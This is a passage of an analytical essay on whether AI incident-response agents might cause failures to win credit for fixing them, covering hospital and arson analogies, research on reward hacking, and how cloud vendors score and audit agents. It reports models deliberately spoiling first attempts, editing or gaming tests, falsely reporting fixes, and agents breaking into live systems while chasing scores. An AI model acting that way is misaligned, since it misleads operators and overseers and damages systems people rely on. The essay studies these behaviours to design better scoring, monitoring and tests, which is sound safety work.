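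Courts don't always accept such advice. Ben Geen, an emergency nurse in Oxfordshire, is serving a life sentence for two murders and for seriously harming 15 other patients. Prosecutors said he stopped patients' breathing because he enjoyed reviving them. Two experts, in statistics and medicine, wrote that the investigation was biased, but the judge kept their opinions from the jury because he considered them only common sense. Gill believes Geen is innocent. The prosecution also had medical evidence and an incident with a syringe, which the two sides interpret differently, so showing that the count was flawed would not be enough to clear him.

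### What an unusual rate can justify

A hospital needs much less evidence to look more closely at a nurse than a court needs to convict her. If her incident rate is unusually high, managers can check drug records, keep blood samples, ask outside doctors to review the deaths, and arrange for her to work alongside someone else. Most of this does little harm to an innocent nurse, especially if they do it quietly. These steps may also uncover faulty equipment or a bad batch of medicine.

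Delay in detecting a killer can lead to more deaths. Colleagues of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who may have killed as many as 250 people, noticed that an unusual number of his patients were dying. The police investigated in 1998 and found too little evidence to charge him. They later discovered that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and falsified their records to make them look ill. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculated that routine monitoring of death rates could have raised the alarm years earlier.

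An ordinary rate doesn't prove that a suspect is innocent, since Oldenburg's death figures looked normal while Niels Högel was murdering patients there. A fall in emergencies after a suspect leaves doesn't prove guilt either, because exceptionally bad runs tend to end anyway.

To convict someone, a court needs evidence that a crime took place and that the suspect committed it, gathered by people who did not simply infer both from the roster. Judging each alleged attack separately, as the court did at Frédéric Péchier's trial, also helps. If a careful search does not find the evidence a poisoner would probably have left, such as missing drugs or abnormal blood results, that should count in the suspect's favour.

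## Tests of AI agents that find and fix faults

No published test or incident report seems to show an AI agent causing an incident to get credit for fixing it. This is weak reassurance, because hardly any tests of repair agents could reveal such behaviour. But researchers have caught language models doing something similar with their own work.

### Spoiling the first attempt

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model to write code that would redraw a chart from a picture. The model saw what its code had drawn and then got a second attempt. When they added a bonus for a second chart that scored higher than the first, the model learned to make its first attempt extremely poor on purpose.

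Suppose the model's best chart is worth 0.8 points, the bonus is 0.5, and only the second chart counts towards the rest of the reward. The model earns 0.8 if it draws its best chart twice, but 1.3 if it first draws a chart worth 0.1 and then draws its best.

Tang and colleagues got their best results by rewarding only the final chart. They also began training with a stage in which the model made one attempt and several attempts to improve it. They trained the model only on the improvements, so that stage never reinforced a bad first attempt.

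*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warned that a model rewarded only for the difference between two attempts might do badly on the first to widen the gap. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to answer a question, argue against their own answer and then decide whether to change it. They write that spoiling the first answer to have something to correct "has been observed in this codebase", but they don't say how often.

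They therefore checked whether their final method had made first answers worse, and found that it hadn't. One model answered 53.3% of questions correctly before training and 55.6% afterwards, compared with 54.1% after training for accuracy alone. The average could still have risen if the model had spoiled a few answers.

Abbasloo and Cheng also tested an existing method called SCoRe. In its second stage, each correct attempt earns 1 point, and the second attempt also earns ten times its improvement over the first.

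| First attempt | Second attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |

If training credits the first attempt with the total, a model that knows the answer gains 9 points by getting it wrong first, but a wrong first answer earns nothing if each attempt is credited only with its own points. SCoRe also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In these runs, the same model's first answers improved to 55.3%, so the bonus did not visibly make them worse.

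A model that spoils its first attempt creates a flaw to earn a reward for removing it, as in the server loop described earlier. But the flaw is a bad draft that harms nobody and that anyone can read. These results show that training can teach the behaviour, but not that an agent looking after a hospital's computers would do the same.

### Repairing working systems

*Incident-Arena* comes much closer to real repair work. Its 20 tasks use working copies of business software, including an online shop and a workplace chat service. Testers plant one or more faults, simulate customer activity and give the agent an hour to restore the service. They ran 3,000 trials with ten models at various effort settings. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest setting, had a pass rate of about 65%.

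After the agent announces that it has finished, hidden checks monitor the service for three minutes under fresh traffic. They also restart the affected part or trigger the fault again, and look for lost data and forbidden changes. For every task, the testers confirmed that a scripted repair passed the checks and that doing nothing failed them.

In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, but 672 of these trials still failed. In 340 of the failed trials, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Some agents stopped while a backlog was still clearing, and others left damage from the original fault, such as duplicated records, unrepaired.

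Another 329 trials failed a safety check, which the paper describes as agents undoing their own success. In 145 of these trials, the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it too far. Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that did. Some of that gap may arise because agents keep making changes when they can see that something is still wrong.

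A false report of success can also be an honest mistake. In a separate stress test, a hidden program put the same database fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, the agent had tested the database during the brief period when it worked.

There is no reliable estimate of how often agents took shortcuts to pass the checks, because the AI models that reviewed the trials disagreed widely. Four models reviewed the same 2,272 trials for suspicious behaviour. GPT-6 Astra flagged 68% of them and Claude Opus 5 flagged 15%. For the most serious category, deliberate gaming of the checks, Astra's figure was 3.2% and Opus 5's was zero. Both models were also among those tested.

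### Clumsiness and motive

The agents that broke what they had fixed gained nothing by it, because each trial ended in a single pass or fail and new damage could only make them fail. Such clumsy damage seems to be common. *Incident-Arena* cites a test on live databases, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

Accidental damage can look like a staged rescue when the agent that caused it also works on the repair. The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent. Can you undo what it did?* describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro wiped a live system and began rebuilding it, causing a 13-hour outage in China of a service that customers use to track their spending. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had given the agent overly broad permissions. Nothing suggests that Kiro caused the failure to get credit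 for fixing it.

Most harmful incidents involving agents may have similarly ordinary causes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline, each with a matched version that lacked only the suspected cause. The reported harm recurred in 89% of 108 replications. Agents using five current models repeated the mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but rarely did harm when the suspected cause was missing. Most of the incidents that had done real harm involved no attacker, and the agent had missed an ordinary hazard while doing its job. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models.

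Agents have also done damage in pursuit of a score. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports that the agents were looking for ways to improve their test scores. But they weren't trying to earn points by repairing the systems they had broken into.

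Testers can establish an agent's motive more easily by changing the reward than by reading its explanation. An agent that creates faults so it can fix them should do so more often when repairs earn points, while a clumsy agent should break things at about the same rate either way.

### What testers miss when they plant every fault

Testers know the cause of each fault they plant, but not necessarily of problems that appear later. Suppose a tester fills a disk. The agent clears it, stops the database, restarts it and reports two incidents resolved. At the end of the trial the disk has space and the database works, so a checker that looks only at the planted fault and the system's final state will give the agent full marks, even though the agent caused the second incident.

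*Incident-Arena* attributes 448 failures to agents changing a setting that the task did not permit them to change. A check of only the final settings would miss a change that the agent had already reversed, so detecting it requires reading the agent's commands.

To detect manufactured danger, testers have to record every failure during the trial, compare these failures with the faults they planted, and trace each extra one to its cause. They also have to give the agent something to gain from causing failures. In *Incident-Arena*, a second repair earns no points, so an agent that would break things for points has no reason to do so there.

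No-fault controls make the extra failures easier to see, because any failure in a healthy system is new. ORCA-bench (Gong et al., 2026) includes 195 of these controls among its 1,079 tasks. Its agents diagnose problems from recorded data and cannot change anything, so they can report a danger that doesn't exist but cannot cause one. According to *Incident-Arena*, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. That figure can include invented causes of real failures, so it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms on healthy systems.

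*Incident-Arena* compares 13 tests of this kind, including itself. Apart from ORCA-bench, only AIOpsLab has any cases with no fault. It has two, and it grades only whether the agent detects a problem. None of the 13 lets an agent change a healthy system and then grades what the agent did. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave if someone paid them for each repair.

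### Old safety games with new models

Researchers have often used small computer games to test whether agents pursue a high score or do the intended task. In 2017 Leike and colleagues published the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine games on small grids. Some have two scores, one that the agent sees and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the games into text and ran four language models through 100 rounds of each game, with up to 50 steps per round. The instructions listed the possible moves but did not explain the goal.

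In one game, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points on the visible score and 3.4 on the hidden one. Making dry tomatoes look watered is similar to an incident-response agent switching off an alarm, although an agent that doesn't know its task may not understand that it is cheating.

In Boat Race, the agent is meant to sail round a circuit and earns points for crossing arrows. GPT-5-mini sometimes moved back and forth between two squares, collecting the points for one arrow without getting any further. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.4 visible points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.1. Getting stuck therefore seems at least as good an explanation as cheating.

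An agent can also behave well by accident. In a game that tests whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the switch-off square for an item to collect and walked into it.

Uncertainty about the goal explains some of the bad results. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 of the model that worked out the task without being told. When they trained smaller models directly on the visible score, that score rose but the hidden one did not, because the models settled on a strategy that scored well early and then stopped exploring. An agent that discovered the break-and-repair loop early in training might also settle on it.

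### Cheating on impossible tasks

Ozer and Nti, of the University of Cincinnati, borrowed ideas from criminology to study when agents cheat. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests and a description of what the program should do. One test contradicted the description, so an honest solution could not pass all five. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, and that the task would be accepted once every test passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote a program that satisfied the contradictory one.

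| Model | Cheated, out of 120 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) |

Asking the models about cheating would not have predicted this. When Ozer and Nti described 200 workplace dilemmas to GPT-5.6 beforehand, it refused the shortcut in all of them.

Ozer and Nti tested two predictions from criminology: that pressure increases cheating and that a watchful guardian reduces it. They told some agents that they had failed repeatedly or faced shutdown, and told some that a human auditor would review every change. Both effects went in the predicted direction, but neither was statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses. Their later, unplanned analyses suggest that the response varies by model. Kimi K3, which they added afterwards, cheated in 57 of 60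 attempts without the auditor warning and in 26 of 60 with it. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every attempt, with or without the warning.

An extra passage in the instructions prevented cheating far better than the auditor did. Under it, the description took priority, and an agent was to leave a contradictory test failing and explain why. With this passage added, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have been a choice between conflicting instructions, since the agents had read that passing every test was what counted. It is harder to excuse the agents for not reporting the conflict. Only 27% of the cheating attempts by the three models in the table ended with a report that clearly explained it to the user.

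### A way to report the fault

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) studied agents that could report a faulty test instead of working around it. Eight models attempted nine programming problems whose automatic tests were faulty. Some agents had a reporting tool, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both. Each row of the table covers 360 attempts.

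| What the agents had | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating, while the other two, both Gemini models, continued. The agents solved about as many problems as before. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real defect.

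The tool came with advice that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that advice from that of having somewhere to report. Nine problems are also too few to show that the method would work on other kinds of fault.

Gomez did not reward the agents for reports. A company that did could receive reports of invented flaws, as curl did, and an agent able to change the system could also create a defect to report. Gomez cites an experiment with several competing agents in which misaligned ones filed false reports to eliminate rivals. A reporting tool therefore seems safest when a report lets an agent stop work without penalty but earns it no other reward.

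In both studies, people or badly written software had created the fault before the agent started work. The studies measure how agents respond to an existing fault, not whether agents would create one.

### Inventing obstacles to avoid the work

An agent might also invent an obstacle as an excuse for unfinished work. For example, it could abandon a repair that was going well and report that it lacked a permission it actually had.

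This is a different fault from manufacturing danger. The agent does less and scores lower, whereas an agent that stages a rescue needs someone to notice its success. A company checking for staged rescues would look for an agent with suspiciously many successes, so it could easily miss one that was quietly failing. The excuse would become a fabricated danger only if the agent pretended to overcome the obstacle and took the credit.

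### Planting bugs for practice

Developers sometimes want a model to create faults. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model in two roles, planting bugs and repairing them. The model puts a bug into a working program and supplies tests that expose it. In the repair role, it tries to fix the bug and earns a reward if the tests pass.

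The planter's reward depends on how often the repairer fixes its bug over several attempts. The reward is highest when the repairer succeeds only occasionally, and the planter loses points when the repairer always or never succeeds. If the planter instead earned a point for every successful repair, it could plant trivial bugs, such as a missing bracket, and both roles would collect points without learning much.

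These bugs are not manufactured danger, because the programs are practice copies and the developers know where each bug came from. But the training rewards a model for breaking software in ways that are hard but possible to repair, and a dishonest repair agent could use the same skill. A model's scores in practice can't show whether it would ever use that skill on a live system.

Abbasloo and Cheng instead reward their model, which argues with itself, for its answers and its judgments of the objections it raises, but never for the objections themselves. The model therefore has no incentive to raise weak objections that it can easily dismiss.

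### An experiment that would answer the question

To find out whether agents cause incidents to get credit for fixing them, testers could have an agent look after an isolated copy of a company's system for a simulated working day. The agent would have permission to change settings and restart services, so it could break things as well as repair them, and the day would continue after each repair. The testers would plant faults on some days and none on others.

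They would then assign each day at random to one of three scoring rules and tell the agent which one applied.

| Scoring rule | Effect of breaking and repairing a service |
|---|---|
| Points for each incident resolved | The agent gains points |
| Points for each minute that customers can use the service | The agent loses points |
| No points, only an instruction to look after the system | The score doesn't change |

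The main result would be the number of failures that the agent caused, repaired and reported as resolved. Clumsy agents would cause some of these failures by accident under every scoring rule, but if they caused clearly more of them when incidents earn points, that would suggest that the reward was responsible.

An agent rewarded for each incident might also break more by accident because it is busier, so the testers should compare failures per command as well as per day. They should also check whether the extra failures were unusually easy to repair, because an agent working for points has a reason to choose failures it can fix, while accidents should include some it can't.

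For each suspicious failure, the testers could restore a saved copy of the system and rerun the same period without the suspected command. They could repeat this removal test as often as they liked. Like the pathologists in a hospital investigation, whoever judges the cause shouldn't know which scoring rule applied.

The experiment needs two groups of agents. Existing agents would show whether current models stage incidents when they learn that repairs earn points. The other group should first train for thousands of simulated days under one of the rules, because an agent may need to cause and repair a fault by chance before it can learn to do so again. The testers should also include, without telling the reviewers, a simple program that deliberately breaks and repairs a server. If the reviewers missed that program, their failure to catch any agents would be little evidence that the agents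 had staged no incidents.

The tests also need to cover many days. If accidents of this kind happen on 2% of days, testers would need about 1,140 days under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. Even if no agent staged an incident in 3,000 days, the true rate could still be as high as one day in 1,000. At that rate, a company with 10,000 such agents might have ten staged incidents a day.

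## Which scoring rules and detection methods carry over to AI agents

In February 2026 the software reliability specialist Lorin Hochstein wrote in Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* that he thought companies were still only evaluating agents that respond to incidents. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large computer systems running. By August Microsoft was using its own agent on more than 3,000 internal services, according to the company's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026). Google and Amazon also use such agents, and Microsoft and Amazon sell them.

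### What the agents may change

Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* explains that Azure SRE Agent can run any Azure cloud command that its permissions allow, except deletions and commands that might expose passwords. For example, it can restart a web service or resize a machine. A new agent has read-only access until its owner grants it more. The owner also chooses between a review mode, in which a person approves each change, and an autonomous mode. Microsoft recommends review mode for production systems, which customers rely on.

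Amazon's cloud business, AWS, moved more slowly. Its agent could investigate but not repair until 25 August 2026, when AWS announced in *What's new* that customers could let it change their systems. This ability is off by default. If a customer turns it on, the agent proposes an exact operation and the steps to reverse it, and AWS says nothing runs until a person approves.

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and other Google engineers, describes an agent called AI Operator that responds first when an alert goes off. It repairs minor incidents by itself but needs a person's approval for critical operations. It can't run commands directly, so a separate program checks each request, confirms that it concerns an open incident, and passes risky ones to a person.

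Some agents only diagnose problems. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one that an Amazon team uses on its own systems. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left an engineer to decide what to do.

### Resolved incidents and saved hours

Microsoft said in August that its agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents and resolved "up to 50%" without human help. In March, it had reported 35,000 incidents mitigated and over 20,000 engineering hours saved every month. Another Microsoft post gives the same number of incidents but 50,000 hours saved over nine months. Saving 20,000 hours a month for nine months would total 180,000, so the two figures for hours agree only if nearly all the savings came in the last few months or Microsoft counted them differently.

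Calculating hours saved also requires a baseline, which is an estimate of how long people would have spent on the same incidents. In *Who Operates the Operators?*, the engineer Mohamed Kadri left out almost all vendors' claims about faster repairs because none of them disclosed a method, a baseline or a sample size. AWS, for example, says that early users reported "up to" 75% less time to resolve an incident, which describes the best result rather than the typical one.

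Google has better evidence for a smaller effect. In its controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10%. The comparison tested advice to engineers, not an agent that makes changes itself.

Counts of the harm agents do are even cruder. Kadri cites a monitoring company's list of 73 incidents that agents caused between January and May 2026, and Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases with no attacker involved. Both companies sell products that such lists help advertise. Nobody knows how many agents were in use or how many cases the lists missed, so the counts don't give a rate of harm.

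### The four conditions, one by one

An agent with permission to change a live system can influence the hazard, whereas a read-only agent can at most report a danger that doesn't exist. Blocking deletions prevents some of the worst outcomes, but a restart can also take a service down. Kadri describes an agent that restarts a slow group of servers when their shared pool of database connections is already 87% full. All the servers then try to reconnect at once, and the service collapses. Google's rule that each action must concern an open incident stops an agent from creating a first incident in a healthy service, but the agent could still use a real incident to cause a second one.

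Companies count rescues. In a guide to its agent's dashboard, Microsoft calls the number of incidents the agent mitigated "the core ROI metric", meaning the main measure of return on investment.

The cause of an outage is often hard to see. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that agents will someday make a complicated incident worse by trying to fix it, and that people will then have to untangle the behaviour of the software and the agents together. An outage that follows a repair is not suspicious in itself, because honest repairs also go wrong. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that some patches for security flaws found by AI had caused system failures.

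Good records help, but they have gaps. When Azure SRE Agent works in a customer's AWS account, the AWS log shows which agent acted but not which investigation it was working on, according to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog page. Someone who finds that the agent restarted a database has to match the time of the restart to an investigation to learn why.

Checks on the agents are also weak. Microsoft's and AWS's agents verify their own repairs, and Google's AI Operator stops work once the alert clears. These checks show that an incident has ended, but not how it began. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists what the software records about each incident, including whether the agent resolved it or helped people resolve it, but the list has no entry for whether the agent caused it.

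Human approval doesn't fill this gap. Vladyslav Budichenko warns in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a set of slides for engineers, that people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions", though he gives no measurements. Even a careful approver sees a real fault and a sensible repair, and nothing in the request would show her that the agent had caused the fault an hour earlier.

All four conditions therefore hold for an agent that can change a live system without approval and whose owner judges it by the incidents it resolves. Removing the agent's ability to make changes is the surest protection, but it also prevents the agent from making repairs.

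### What takes the place of wages and fear

The volunteers near Ragusa wanted money, and the firefighters in Louisiana were bored. An AI agent earns no wages, and there is no evidence that it feels a thrill when an alarm goes off. The count of resolved incidents affects its behaviour only if something connects the two.

Scoring rules apply most directly to training, because an agent rewarded for each incident it resolves can learn the break-and-repair loop described earlier. No company seems to have said that it trains agents on how many live incidents they resolve. Google tests new versions of its agent every night on recent incidents, compares their proposed repairs with those that human experts approved, and uses the results to decide which versions to release. An agent can't improve that score by causing incidents, as long as any incidents it caused are kept out of the test. AWS says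 it does not use customers' data to train models.

Choosing agents by score can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a company tries two versions of an agent on similar groups of services, and each group has 20 incidents that the agent didn't cause. The careful version resolves 18 of them. The clumsy version also resolves 18, but it accidentally crashes ten more services and quickly restarts them all, which brings its total to 28 of 30. The company keeps the clumsy version because it has resolved more incidents and has a higher success rate (93% against 90%). After several rounds of such choices, all the company's agents might break things often, although none did so to gain credit.

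Microsoft's *Track Incident Value* advises owners to treat a consistently low success rate as a signal to rewrite the agent's instructions or give it more autonomy. More autonomy makes sense if the rate is low because the agent was waiting for approvals, but not if its repairs were bad.

An agent's notes can also preserve a bad habit. In one of Microsoft's illustrations, an agent finds a service using 94% of its memory, recalls that a restart worked last time, and proposes another. Memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident resolved. If a programming fault is slowly filling the memory, the problem will come back, and each restart will count as a new rescue. This is neglect rather than sabotage, but an owner who judges the agent by its number of rescues has no reason to object.

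The threat of prison has no direct equivalent for AI agents. P, the penalty the guard would suffer if caught, works for an agent in training only if the developers detect the sabotage and subtract the penalty from the reward. Warning an agent that an auditor is watching is less reliable, since the warning changed the behaviour of only some models in Ozer and Nti's tests. Developers do have an advantage over fire chiefs because they can correct every copy of an agent, while dismissing an arsonist doesn't change the other firefighters.

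Developers can give an AI agent a weight on the victim's harm, h, without relying on conscience. They can train the agent to avoid damage and then test whether it does, which no hospital can do with its nurses.

### Four ways to keep score

Suppose a service has ten incidents a month, and people take an hour to repair each one. A company tries three agents on identical copies of the service. The repairer fixes every incident in 30 minutes. The preventer stops four incidents from happening and fixes the other six in 30 minutes each. The saboteur fixes the ten natural incidents in 30 minutes each but also causes five more, which it fixes in ten minutes each.

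| Scoring rule | Repairer | Preventer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents resolved | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| Minutes of downtime (fewer is better) | 300 | 180 | 350 |
| Incidents resolved, minus incidents the agent caused | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Minutes of downtime saved, compared with a similar service without an agent | 300 | 420 | 250 |

**Credit per incident resolved** needs only the company's existing incident records, but it ranks the saboteur first and the preventer last. Average repair time, which vendors like to advertise, also favors the saboteur over the repairer. The saboteur takes 23 minutes per incident and the repairer takes 30, because the incidents the saboteur causes are easy to fix.

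The count also depends on what the company calls one incident. In the system Somarouthu describes, when ten agents notice the same problem, the team responsible gets a single report. Without such a rule, an agent could earn credit ten times for one outage.

**Credit for system health**, measured here by downtime, ranks the three agents correctly. An agent can still cheat by hiding outages or avoiding useful work. Since security patches sometimes cause failures, an agent that decides when to install them could reduce downtime by leaving known flaws unpatched. It could also rent far more computing power than the service needs. An agent will also score badly in a month when its supplier has a power cut.

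This rule requires a measure of customer experience that the agent can't alter. One possible source is Detectr, a Google system that finds outages by grouping complaints from customer support, forums and social media. Customers would still complain if an agent switched off an alarm.

**Credit net of incidents the agent caused** looks fairer than it is. In the table the company has traced all five staged incidents, and the saboteur still ties with the repairer, because each one earned a point before it lost one. If the company traces only some of them, sabotage pays. Suppose a resolved incident earns 1 point, the company traces a share d of those the agent caused, and it deducts k points for each one it traces. Staging an incident is then worth

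1 − dk

A company that traces 40% of the incidents its agents cause has to deduct more than 2.5 points for each one it traces to make sabotage unprofitable. But a large deduction also punishes honest accidents, so an agent might avoid any risky repair, and every agent gains by obscuring what it did. An agent that prevents incidents still ranks last. The rule also requires a reliable finding about the cause of every incident, which is the hardest data to get.

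**Credit against comparable systems without the agent** produces the right ranking and also shows whether the agent is worth having. A power cut that affects every service no longer counts against the agent. The company needs to measure downtime in the same way for a randomly chosen group of services that run without the agent and that the agent cannot influence. Small groups give unreliable results.

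The saboteur's score is positive under this rule too, because it saves 250 minutes a month compared with having no agent. That result doesn't rule out staged incidents, so a company that might be very pleased with this figure alone also has to compare the agent with a better one.

Customers' downtime is the best of these measures for everyday scoring, and the company can use random comparisons to choose between versions of an agent. Under both methods, an agent that commits sabotage does worse even if nobody catches it. The company still has to look for sabotage, because an agent may have learned it elsewhere.

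### Comparing rates when every guard is the same

The night guard's employer could compare him with guards at other warehouses, but a company that runs one agent on 3,000 services would be comparing copies of the same agent. If training taught the agent to cause incidents, every copy may do it and none will stand out. If one copy has far more incidents than the rest, the most likely reason is that its service is unreliable.

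The base-rate problem is different for AI agents because the company can use evidence from every copy of a version to judge whether that version causes incidents. With nurses, investigators are looking for one rare offender. The same odd restart on hundreds of services needs an explanation, even though one on a single service would mean little.

The company can create the missing comparison group by leaving some services without the agent. If Microsoft, for instance, kept its agent off a random 5% of 3,000 services, it would have 150 for comparison. Users of those services would lose whatever benefit the agent brings, so services where an outage could hurt someone might have to keep it.

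A company could also assign agents from different developers to its services at random. Somarouthu's team already uses a similar mix, putting its most ambiguous questions to models from three providers and treating disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. Random assignment would expose a fault found in only one developer's agent, but not one that all the agents had acquired from similar training.

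### Taking the agent away

Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses all agent actions in progress and blocks new ones. They built it for emergencies, but a similar control would allow a removal test, in which a company pauses the agent in randomly chosen weeks and counts how many incidents begin. Unlike doctors who suspect a parent of making a child ill, the company could bring the agent back and repeat the test as often as it liked.

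A test that pauses an agent to see whether incidents fall should count incidents that start during the pause, not those that remain open, because repairs will probably be slower without the agent. Some faults take days to appear, so the agent's last change before the pause could cause an outage during the pause. If the agent had taken over routine maintenance, incidents might rise when it stopped, even if it had been staging some beforehand. People would have to do that maintenance during the pause to make the comparison fair.

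With software, engineers can sometimes run a more precise version of the test by replaying events without the suspected command, as described earlier. For a live system, they also have to feed the saved copy a recording of the customers' traffic. Many failures don't happen every time, so one replay proves little. If the service fails in 18 of 20 replays with the command and in one of 20 without it, the command almost certainly caused most of those failures.

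This works well for failures like a full disk, but badly when the failure depended on split-second timing, another company's payment system, or thousands of customers pressing "retry". In the last case, the recorded traffic reflects how customers responded to the original outage, so it doesn't show what they would have done without it.

### Reading the record

AWS keeps a journal of its agent's reasoning and actions, and the agent can't alter past entries. The journal serves much the same purpose as hidden cameras in hospitals. Those cameras are installed only after someone becomes suspicious, and a child has to be left in danger while they collect evidence. The journal avoids these main drawbacks because it records every agent from the start.

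In the system Somarouthu describes, 96.9% of the agent's requests to other software only read information. If that share is typical, a person checking the log for sabotage could start with the other 31 or so of every 1,000 requests. The reviewer would probably have to check a larger share if the agent had more power to make repairs. The commands and their times are better evidence than the reasons the agent gave, which may be incomplete or wrong.

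An agent can also cause a change indirectly, by requesting it from another agent. Google and Microsoft are connecting agents so that one can request help from another. If the network team's agent makes a damaging change at the request of the database team's agent, the command will be recorded under the network agent's name. The reviewer needs both agents' records and a way to link them.

### An investigator who isn't the suspect

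Companies often ask the agent to explain an incident. AI Operator, for example, decides on a root cause before it chooses a repair. That is reasonable during an outage, but if its account becomes the official one, the agent may be investigating an incident it caused, like John Orr investigating his own fires.

Google requires the agent that writes a piece of code to be separate from the one that tests it, so that they don't share mistaken assumptions. Incident reviews could apply the same principle by giving the reviewer a list of every change made before the outage, with the names removed. The reviewer would decide which change caused the outage before learning who made it.

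Most existing automatic reviews rate the agent's help without checking whether the agent caused the problem. Microsoft's software scores each completed job from 1 to 5 on how well the agent resolved it, so an agent that had caused the problem could still get a 5. AWS's reviews end with a verdict of "helpful" or "not helpful".

If an AI reviewer is built on the same model as the agent, the two may overlook the same things, so people should check a random sample of the reviewer's findings. The sample should include trivial incidents that the agent fixed within minutes, since those are the easiest to stage.

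### Planted faults and healthy systems

Seeded faults can measure how well investigators trace incidents, but they can't directly reveal a staged rescue, because the testers caused them. Suppose testers secretly cause 20 outages on a copy of the system, using the kinds of command the agent uses, and the investigators trace eight correctly. Their detection rate is about 40%, and the company needs this rate to set the deduction in the net score. With only 20 outages, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. To allow for the low end of that range, the company would have to deduct more than five points for each traced incident, rather than the 2.5 points suggested by a 40% rate.

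The agent may behave better if it recognises a test. *Incident-Arena* tries to prevent this by giving agents plain, brief instructions with no hint of a test. A company can make tests realistic more easily by copying one of its own services.

In a no-fault control, testers set off an alarm on a healthy service. The agent should change nothing and report a false alarm. Google requires the systems its agents use to offer a trial run, which predicts what a command would do without carrying it out. Testers could use trial runs to see what the agent tries to do without putting customers at risk.

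A false alarm mainly tests whether the agent invents a fault to explain it. An agent that stages rescues is more likely to reveal itself when the system is healthy, no alarm has sounded, and resolving the next incident would earn it credit. The control therefore has to include long quiet periods in a copy of the system where the agent's commands take effect.

### Two hundred services

Suppose a company has 200 similar services and gives an agent to 100 of them, chosen at random. Over the next month, the services with the agent have 30 incidents and the others have 20.

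The company chose the agent's services at random, so nobody could have steered it towards the worst ones. The best estimate is that the agent added ten incidents, an increase of 50%. But if the agent made no difference and the 50 incidents were unrelated, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time. The result is compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer incidents to almost three times as many.

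The incidents may also be related. If the agent applied one faulty setting to ten services on the same afternoon, those ten incidents are one mistake. Counting them once would leave 21 against 20.

If the agent really increases incidents by half, the company needs about 190 incidents in total, or about four months of data, for an 80% chance of a clear result. At the same rates, the totals after four months would be 120 and 80, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The company should decide on the four months in advance, because if it checks every week and stops at the first alarming result, it will accuse many harmless agents.

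Even a clear result wouldn't show that the agent had staged anything, because it might be reporting small faults that nobody used to notice. The agent might also be worth keeping despite the extra incidents. If the 30 incidents in services with the agent lasted 20 minutes each and the 20 in services without it lasted 45, customers had 600 minutes of downtime with the agent and 900 without it.

| Explanation | What the company would expect to find |
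|---|---|
| Chance | The gap shrinks over the following months |
| Better reporting | The extra incidents are ones that customers never noticed |
| Clumsiness | The agent's changes come before the extra incidents, whatever earns it credit |
| Staged rescues | The agent's changes come before the extra incidents mainly when resolving incidents earns credit, and the faults are unusually easy to repair |

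The company should first recount the incidents in both groups using a measure of customers' experience that doesn't depend on the agent. If the gap remains, reviewers who don't know which services have the agent should establish what caused each incident. They may find that the agent changed something shortly before 12 of the 30 incidents. That wouldn't show that the agent caused them, because an agent is most active on services that are already in trouble. The reviewers should also check how often similar changes led to no incident, and replay the suspicious incidents without the agent's command.

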